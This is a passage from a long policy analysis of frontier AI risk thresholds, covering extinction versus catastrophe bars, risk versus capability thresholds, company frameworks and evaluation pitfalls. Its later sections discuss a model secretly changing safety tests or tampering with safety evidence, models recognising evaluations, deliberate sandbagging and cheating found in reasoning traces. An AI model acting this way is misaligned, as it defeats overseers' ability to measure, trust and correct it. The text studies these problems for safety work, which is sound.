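Part of the legal argument comes from Kasirzadeh, who points out that lawmakers can target specific, observable failures without ruling on scenarios about superintelligence. The rest is a reconstruction. After a catastrophe, investigators can count the dead and trace what the model contributed, and a court can assign blame, but after extinction nobody would be left to do so.

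A permanent loss without extinction could be almost as hard to establish. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has taken over the world and a resistance movement that hopes to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that AI has made the regime permanent, so everyone else is living through an existential catastrophe without being able to prove it.

However, the decision to release a model comes before any harm, so a regulator must rely on prediction whether the feared event would kill thousands or billions. A court can check whether a company ran the required tests, whether the model showed a described ability, and whether the promised safeguards were in place. It could do this just as well under a law meant to prevent extinction. The argument is strong for liability after an event, but for decisions about release, clear descriptions of abilities and duties matter more than the size of the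 harm.

### Catastrophes that lead to worse ones

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued in an early blog post that someone who cares above all about humanity's long-term future still has a reason to worry about disasters short of extinction. The post distinguishes level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from level 2 events, which cause extinction.

The post argues that, for almost every kind of risk, level 1 events are far more likely than level 2 events. Civilisation would probably recover from a level 1 event, but it might not. Multiplying the probability of a level 1 event by the probability that civilisation fails to recover gives a long-term danger in roughly the same range as the danger from level 2 events. For instance, if level 1 events were 50 times as likely as level 2 events, and civilisation failed to recover from one in 50, the two dangers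 would be equal.

The doubt about recovery comes from how little anyone knows about the causes of progress. Historians disagree about whether something like the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed about 5% of the world's population or less, so they say little about larger shocks. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it struck before the rapid progress of recent centuries began. Open Philanthropy suggests several ways in which a disaster could do lasting damage:

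- Science could stall for decades, leaving time for another disaster to strike.
- An authoritarian regime could take hold and use advanced technology to make its power permanent.
- Less careful people could end up developing advanced AI in a more violent world.

One objection is that a catastrophe could warn people to prepare for something worse. Open Philanthropy replies that such lessons tend to be narrow. People still often cite the 1918 influenza to argue for biosecurity, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. The warning also would not make up for hundreds of millions of deaths.

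The claim that extinction is less likely than a lesser catastrophe is harder to defend for AI, which Open Philanthropy names as a possible exception. It quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that enough people could survive a nuclear war or a pandemic in stocked bunkers for humanity to continue, but that a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors if it saw them as a threat to its goals. For AI, then, extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe.

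Hundreds of millions of deaths is also far more than the thousands in OpenAI's definition. An attack that kills 3,000 people would rarely endanger civilisation. Small events can set off large ones, as the assassination of two people in Sarajevo did in 1914, but the number of deaths is a poor guide to which ones will. The argument strongly supports guarding against pandemics and great-power war, but only weakly supports a bar set at thousands of deaths.

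### The deaths of 99% and of everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known reason to treat extinction separately in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars is much greater.

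A war that killed 99% of the roughly 8 billion people alive would take 7.92 billion lives, and killing everyone would take another 80 million. Anyone who counts only those deaths must conclude that going from peace to 99% dead is 99 times as bad as going from 99% to 100%. Parfit's answer depends on what could happen afterwards. Eighty million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants could live on for a very long time, while extinction would rule that out.

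This reasoning holds only if future lives count heavily, which they don't on some of the views Greaves describes. It also depends on the survivors recovering. If Open Philanthropy is right to doubt that they would, humanity may also lose its future in the war that kills 99% of people, and the difference Parfit saw between that war and extinction is smaller.

Greaves also shows why extinction alone is too narrow a target. A nuclear war could leave a small population that never rebuilds advanced technology. A totalitarian regime could take permanent control and make most future lives miserable. Greaves therefore favours defining an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown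 would count, even though a good future would still be possible. An existential catastrophe could therefore begin with very few deaths, and a scale based on deaths and dollars could miss it.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI model creates a 1% chance of an event that kills 10,000 people, and that 1 in 100 such events ends in extinction. The expected deaths from the event itself are 1% of 10,000, or 100. The chance of extinction is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that adds about 800,000 expected deaths.

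Extinction therefore accounts for nearly all of the expected deaths, even without counting future generations. It would account for most of them as long as more than 1 in 800,000 such events ended in extinction. But this does not yet tell the developer what to do. Suppose it could pay for one of two safeguards:

| Safeguard | Expected deaths prevented from the event itself | Expected deaths prevented from extinction |
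|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the event | 50 | 400,000 |
| Cut the chance that the event ends in extinction by 90% | 0 | 720,000 |

If the only safeguard available is the one that halves the chance of the event, a developer worried about 10,000 deaths and a developer worried about extinction would both choose it. The risk of extinction would affect how much they were willing to spend, but not what they spent it on. If both safeguards are available, they would choose differently. Shulman and Thornley give a real example of the second kind, refuges to help civilisation recover, which would do little for most people alive today. Priorities would also differ if extinction could happen without the smaller event, because preventing that event would not remove the other route to extinction.

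The result also depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 100, which nobody can measure. If the true figure were 1 in 10 million, extinction would add only 8 expected deaths to the 100. Richards and colleagues compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The example involves no infinite loss, but its result still depends on a guessed probability.

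### Weapons misuse and loss of control

If weapons misuse and loss of control need different safeguards, a focus on catastrophe could direct too much effort to misuse. This concern is inferred, but current policies give it some support. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists three risks that the main frontier companies track: cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research. The usual fear with the first two is that a person will misuse the model. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, prioritizes cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks".

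In its 2025 framework, OpenAI puts several abilities related to loss of control in a separate group for further research. They include acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly on tests, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI says these abilities could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It separates them because some need better threat models before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Changing the number of deaths in the definition of severe harm would fix neither problem, though better tests might.

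A bar set at catastrophe can also cover loss of control. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because rapid progress could make it harder to keep control of the system. Karnofsky calls the risks from rogue AI and global power imbalances "speculative and highly debatable", but proposes a threshold for automated AI research, partly because the stakes could be so high.

### Sabotage that kills nobody now

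One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside major AI companies, where a system might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

An AI system writing code for its developer could secretly change a safety test so that the next model passes despite a dangerous flaw. If, to use another invented number, this raised the chance of a disaster killing 10 million people by one percentage point, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, far more than OpenAI's "thousands", even if nobody died that year. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable is also hard to apply, because nobody feels a rise in probability and the disaster may never happen.

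Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. This solves part of the problem, because the loss happens when the odds change, even if nobody notices. If the event had to actually destroy most of the future's value, nobody could classify the sabotage until its effects had played out. But a rise of one percentage point in the risk would not remove a large enough fraction of expected value to meet Greaves's definition, so the sabotage would increase existential risk without being an existential catastrophe itself.

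A threshold based on increased odds of catastrophe, such as Anthropic's, therefore suits this case better than a death count or a definition of existential catastrophe. But the increase is hard to measure. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, so finding no sabotage is weak evidence that none has occurred. Developers have to test whether a system could sabotage their work without being caught, and monitor and restrict what it does inside the company.

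### Harm below the bar

Other critics think the catastrophe bar is too high. Kasirzadeh, like Richards and colleagues, mainly criticizes talk of extinction, but much of the criticism also applies to a bar of thousands of deaths. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws and that researchers have limited attention, while AI already contributes to surveillance, biased decisions and harm to workers. Rules against extreme risks can also conflict with other goals. For instance, limits on publishing models might keep a dangerous system from spreading but could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies.

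Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes. Kasirzadeh fears that a focus on extreme scenarios will crowd out work on practical fixes and persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. The examples of rules people can agree on, such as making self-driving cars obey speed limits, concern harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

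Karnofsky gives the best reason for keeping the bar high. If-then commitments can force a company to delay a model and its benefits, so they must prevent enough harm to justify the delay. They suit dangers whose safeguards are expensive or take years to prepare. If a cheap measure would remove a risk, the company should adopt it without waiting for a threshold. Society can also adapt to some harms as they appear. For example, banks might adapt to a rise in AI-assisted fraud.

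This reasoning justifies a high bar for delaying a release, but not for every duty placed on developers. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and laws can add duties that are less burdensome than a delay. Kasirzadeh proposes an incident database modelled on aviation's confidential reports of near misses. Reporting a failure that injured one person would take a company little effort, and regulators could learn from it without waiting for thousands of deaths.

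## From a feared harm to a threshold that can be tested

Once a company has decided which harms count as extreme, it has to work out which models could cause them. It can set a limit in two ways. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that the company will accept, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills thousands. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as helping a biology graduate make a known pathogen. Evaluators can test a model for an ability, but the probability of harm has to be estimated.

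Most thresholds that AI companies have published are capability thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They may define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so a company can keep the promise without stating a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines what stating a probability would add.

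### Two uses for a tolerated probability

In most industries that have risk thresholds, companies use them directly in decisions, adding safety measures until the estimated risk is below the limit. An AI developer could do this before each release.

Applying a risk limit directly keeps attention on how likely and how large the harm is, which is what the public cares about, whereas an alarming ability may turn out harmless in practice. Like any rule fixed in advance, it also makes inconvenient results harder to explain away. Regulators can let developers find the cheapest way to meet the limit, which helps while safeguards are still changing.

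The estimate is the weak point because past incidents provide little data, and companies know their models while governments know more about potential attackers. A company that needs an estimate below the limit also has a reason to produce a low one. To counter this incentive, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack.

A developer can instead use a risk threshold indirectly, to set its capability thresholds. It first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then builds a risk model, which maps how an ability could lead to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that amount. That level becomes the capability threshold. Staff then test for the ability and do not need a new risk estimate before every launch. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new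 general requirements.

If a company uses risk estimates only to set capability thresholds, its launch decisions don't depend directly on the least reliable numbers. It can also set its biology and cyber thresholds at the same level of risk, so that it doesn't put most of its effort into the smaller danger. But a risk model will leave out some routes to harm, and a capability threshold can go out of date.

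Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, and using risk thresholds to help set them. Comparing a model's estimated risk directly with a risk threshold could be an extra check, but until estimates improve, they do not want that comparison alone to decide whether a model is trained or released. An estimate above the threshold could instead require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

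### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Under US aviation guidance, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries have a similar band between two limits, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

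How much risk a limit allows depends on its units as well as its number. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit has about a 1-in-330,000 chance of such a failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 of them would have one about every 33 years. An AI limit would likewise need to specify whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. If ten companies each accept a separate 1-in-10,000 risk, the public faces a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000.

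Dividing the danger into types has the same effect. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total.

Regulators do not agree on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to 1 in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries. Some looked at risks people already accept, such as driving, and US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit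 per death, then applied that ratio to shipping. This would be a poor method for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

Aviation shows that a limit on a probability can be useful even when nobody can observe that probability directly. No test programme could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. AI developers have much less data of this kind, and unlike mechanical faults, the people who attack their safeguards learn from failed attempts.

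### An invented example

Suppose that five groups a year try to make and release a pathogen. A model without working safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and the safeguards fail against 1% of groups. All three numbers are invented. The model then adds

5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.001

successful attacks a year, or about 1 chance in 1,000. If the company tolerates only 1 in 10,000, it must cut the failure rate of its safeguards from 1% to 0.1%.

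The next table changes one guess at a time.

| Change | Added chance of an attack per year | Highest safeguard failure rate that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 50 attempts a year | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| One attempt every two years | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| The model adds 10 percentage points | 1 in 200 | 0.02% |
| The model adds 0.2 percentage points | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
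| Safeguards fail against 10% of groups | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |

The calculation multiplies three guesses, so an error in any one changes the result by the same factor, and errors in the same direction multiply. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The lowest figure is well within the limit, and the highest is 270 times the limit.

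The yearly risk also depends on what "fail" means. Suppose the company's 1% is the share of individual requests that got past the safeguards. A group that tries 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 16.

The same arithmetic can produce a capability threshold. If safeguards fail against 1% of groups, the company can accept a model that adds up to 0.2 percentage points to a group's chance of success. Without safeguards, it can accept only 0.002 points, or one extra success in 50,000 attempts. No experiment could detect so small an effect. Researchers would need almost 800 people in each arm of an experiment to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing even a 1% success rate from a 3% one. Developers therefore have to choose an ability that tests can measure and argue that it marks roughly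 the point where the risk becomes too high.

### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which abilities to track most closely. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to lead to harm that is severe, newly possible, and either immediate or impossible to repair. None of the criteria sets a minimum probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that "plausible" seems to require only a probability above zero.

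For each tracked ability, OpenAI describes a High level, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical level, at which it creates a danger with no ready precedent. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines its critical capability levels as the minimum abilities a model needs to cause harm through those paths. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels for smaller but still significant harms.

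The table compares the main thresholds for weapons, along with OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat or, working alone, carry out the full production of a regulated or new biological one | Not stated |
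| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and use a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
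| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | The same actors | Carry out such attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Every OpenAI researcher | Work as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
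| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Nobody, because the model automates the research | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | For speed, the rate of progress in 2024 |

All three companies' lower weapons thresholds concern people with modest skills or resources, presumably because they far outnumber experts. The thresholds differ most in how they describe the danger. OpenAI asks whether the model gives "meaningful" help, which is a question about the model. Google DeepMind asks whether that help adds expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed. Two companies could therefore get the same test results from identical models and reach different conclusions.

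A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, lets evaluators see risk that builds up in small steps. Suppose each of ten successive models adds half a percentage point to an attacker's chance of success. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but together they add 5 points. The drawback is that evaluators have to recreate the conditions of an increasingly distant year. For example, a control group using ordinary web search in 2026 may find AI-written answers at the top of the results.

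Anthropic's wording for new weapons shows how hard it is to describe the right ability. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the April 2026 version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors build weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. That same month, Anthropic wrote that many existing models already provided significant help if the language was taken at face value. It considered this reading too literal and planned to revise the text. By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced "significantly help" with the ability to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and had lowered the scale of harm to events comparable to COVID-19. The new description is more specific, but testing it well would require help from some of those same specialists.

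OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a different problem. One of its indicators is a fivefold speed-up in AI progress, which staff could confirm only after months of rapid progress, when the feared loss of oversight might already have begun. OpenAI calls this indicator "lagging" and pairs it with a "leading" one, a superhuman research agent. Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research also concerns an acceleration that has already happened.

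OpenAI's wording may soon change. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Risk models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to estimate the probabilities that these thresholds leave out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the point that a model's capabilities are only the source of the risk. Its method has six steps:

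1. Define the scenarios, including who attacks whom and how.
2. Break each scenario into a risk model.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that track the relevant ability.
5. Estimate how much the AI model adds.
6. Combine the results into an overall estimate.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks. It used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds. Because human panels are slow and expensive, it also experimented with language models as simulated experts. The estimates were very uncertain, but writing down specific numbers let experts see exactly which step they disagreed about.

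*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many events so that evidence about one changes the estimates for the others. It also warns that a number is useless unless it leads to action. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls for models that can estimate the chance of exceeding a given level of harm within a given time. Regulators could then set measurable red lines for intolerable risk, which the Seoul promise left open. As of April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still considered risk modelling for frontier AI underdeveloped compared with that in other safety-critical industries.

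*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tried to find common thresholds for the leading companies and got very different results for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of cyberattack, it multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm expected without AI. It started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausibly $100 billion to $1 trillion). Under its assumptions, releasing a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the public without special restrictions would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

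Many of the inputs were the researchers' own guesses. Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion came from common crimes such as phishing, and the calculation left out the benefit of AI that helps defenders. If defenders offset all the harm from those common crimes, about $18 billion would remain. The estimate is also hard to compare with the $1 billion limit, which comes from California's definition of a single catastrophic incident, because the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones.

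The proposed cyber threshold was based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on the dollar estimate. A model would cross it by completing the attack at least once in a fixed number of trials. Earlier models had never done so, but in tests of models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Evaluators would also have to fix how much computing effort the model may use, because success rises with effort and showed no sign of levelling off. A first success is easy to verify and marks a new level of ability, but it doesn't establish that the risk has become intolerable.

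For biological weapons, the paper found too little evidence to propose a number. It divided an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. To use invented percentages, suppose a model raises the chance of sound planning from 20% to 80%, while the chance of completing everything else stays at 0.5%. The attacker's overall chance rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, but stays low because the model has done little about the practical obstacles. Some obstacles can be overcome in more than one way, however. If an attacker has two independent ways to acquire a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

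Most existing tests focus on planning and on the written knowledge needed for enhancement. Researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with preparation and delivery, which may matter most. This is also the biggest gap in the risk model, so a company faces it whether it estimates a probability or only tests for capability thresholds.

### Stated and unstated guesses

Critics of risk thresholds can reasonably doubt that a limit of 1 in 10,000 is useful when the estimate might be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. A company could also choose inputs that produce the estimate it wants and present the result as science. A test of a model's abilities at least produces a result that others can try to reproduce.

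The usual reply is that capability thresholds depend on the same guesses, left unstated. Koessler and colleagues note that companies already make implicit judgements about acceptable risk whenever they decide to develop or release a model. A company that requires strong safeguards only once a model can help novices carry out an attack has in effect judged that less capable models add a tolerable risk. It has also made assumptions about how many novices would try and how well its safeguards would hold. If it considers only whether a harm is possible, and not how likely it is, it may set the threshold too low and hold back a useful model for little benefit.

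The phrase "additional expected harm" in Google DeepMind's policy has no meaning without an estimate of probability. OpenAI says in its legal compliance document that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its risk tiers describe abilities and give no probabilities. The same information is missing for safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its protections against misuse work. In the invented example, it would be unclear whether a failure rate of 1% is low enough or whether it must be 0.1%.

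The reply is a convincing reason to publish the guesses, but it does not show that a risk estimate should decide a release. Rough estimates can settle clear cases. In the cyber calculation, the estimated harm from public release stays well above $1 billion a year even if the world's cybercrime losses are only $100 billion. The conclusion about a release limited to vetted users is much less certain because it depends heavily on guesses about how well the vetting works. In close cases like this, a company also has the most to gain from adjusting the inputs.

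Timing also favours using risk thresholds indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A company that estimates probabilities months before a launch does not yet know which estimates would let its next model through. But those estimates will become outdated. If the number of groups attempting an attack rises from five a year to 50, the risk grows tenfold while the model's test scores stay the same, and a company that looks only at the scores will not notice. To guard against this, it could publish the number of attempts, added chance of success and safeguard failure rate it assumed for each threshold, and review the threshold whenever one of them changes.

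## When a result shows that a threshold has been crossed

Once a company has published a threshold, its staff have to decide whether each new model crosses it. They can conclude that the model is below the threshold, that it is above it, or that they cannot rule out that it is above. If the result is inconclusive, the people in charge must either take the action the threshold is supposed to trigger, without proof that the model has crossed it, or wait for evidence that may take months to arrive.

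### Acting without proof

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required staff to show that a model was far enough below each threshold to stay there even if users later improved it, barring a surprising advance. If they could not show this, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would strengthen the safeguards and test the model again to check that it did not need an even higher level of safeguards.

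Developers have good reasons to act even when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. A trial with human participants can take longer than the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Abilities also tend to improve gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a model starts to give "significant" help. And a false alarm, which costs money and blocks some biologists' legitimate questions, does less harm than missing a real danger.

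Other developers reached the same position. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer, under its High safeguards for biology. It applied these safeguards even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Adding safeguards as a precaution has a drawback, because the company then no longer needs to find out how capable the model is and may know little more when the next model arrives.

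### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first acted on an inconclusive result on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Until then, all its models had met the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) standard. The stricter ASL-3 standard applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's tests, describes a trial that measured uplift, or how much more people can do with the model than without it. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and two others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans.

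| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (± 13 points) | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (± 11 points) | 1.7 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% (± 13 points) | 2.5 times |

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4. It kept Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, at ASL-2.

Within the stated margins, the uplift from Opus 4 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times. The trial also measured written plans, and writing a good plan doesn't show that someone could build a working weapon. Anthropic used other evidence too, including virology questions and a test of whether the model could design DNA sequences that get past the checks run by companies that sell synthetic DNA. But none of it established that a novice with Opus 4 could complete an attack, and Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model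 had definitively passed the threshold.

Anthropic called its decision precautionary and provisional. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its servers, which makes it harder for a thief to copy the model's weights unnoticed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next standard, ASL-4.

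The result therefore changed the terms of the release but did not stop it. Anthropic could still release the model because it had built the safeguards before it needed them. The safeguards did not work perfectly afterwards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report of that month, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not noticed earlier.

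### Low scores

A low score may reflect poor elicitation instead of a lack of ability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) projected that at the start of 2026, AI agents with a simple set-up would solve 54% of the problems on a test of fixing real software bugs, while the best-engineered agents would solve 87%. An evaluator who used the simple set-up would miss much of what a determined user could get from similar models.

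Users can also improve a model after testing ends. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei et al., 2025) considered a hypothetical attacker limited to eight hours on a single advanced AI chip. Repeated attempts, better prompts and a little extra training raised the agent's performance on a set of hacking problems by more than 40% relative to its starting level. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a model to be reassessed once six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated, but an attacker like the one in the study could improve a model within hours.

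Another problem is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means roughly that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as those in which OpenAI's Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. But a model that recognises a test of its abilities could also do badly on purpose.

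Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues split into two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to hide their abilities. The other team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging, partly because a good imitation of a weaker model looks just like a weaker model. Further training worked better, and a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the hidden performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

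Evaluators can also read a model's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. It also revealed many cases of cheating, which can inflate a score.

### High scores

A model may have seen a test's answers during training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in a popular software test. They showed models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it. The models were right up to 76% of the time for projects in the test, but at most 53% of the time for projects outside it. Some of that gap probably comes from memorization.

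A different problem arises when a test becomes too easy for every new model. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 14.5 hours. The plausible range was 6 to 98 hours, because the model solved nearly all of METR's tasks. Such a result shows that the model is capable, but gives little indication of how far it is from a threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

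Many test tasks are also much easier than a real attack, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model would help a novice in the laboratory. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. But when Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, only 5.2% of those with AI help completed a set of tasks resembling steps in making a virus, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

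That trial does not show that the models were harmless either. The two percentages represent four and five people, so the comparison is very weak. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025. A company deciding on this evidence would again be unable to rule out that the threshold had been crossed.

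### How much a good result should reassure

An invented example shows how test errors affect a verdict. Suppose evaluators think, before testing a model, that there is a 20% chance it has a dangerous ability. Their test has a 10% false-alarm rate, meaning it wrongly flags one in ten models that lack the ability.

If 200 of 1,000 such models have the ability, a test that catches 85% of capable models misses 30 of them. It also correctly clears 720 of the other 800, so 750 models test negative, and 30 of those, or 4%, have the ability. A test that catches only 60% of capable models misses 80. If it clears the same 720, then 80 of the 800 models that test negative, or 10%, have the ability.

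| Share of capable models caught | Chance of the ability after a negative result | Chance of the ability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 68% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% |

Even with the better test, about a third of positive results are false. If the company wants a model that tests negative to have no more than a 1% chance of being capable, its test must detect more than 96% of capable models.

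A second test can help. If it also catches 85% of models that have the capability, and its errors are independent of the first test's, two negative results bring the chance that the model has the capability down to about 0.7%. But if the model recognises both tests and deliberately underperforms on them, the chance stays near 4%, so ten tests with the same weakness can be less useful than two very different ones.

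The starting estimate also matters, and it should rise as models improve. If evaluators start from 50% instead of 20%, a negative result on the better test leaves a 14% chance. A company that gets the same negative result on the same test a year later therefore has less reason to be reassured.

### A threshold for automated AI research

So far, the hardest results to judge concern AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic defined two thresholds for this: the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company, and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. An early checkpoint was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

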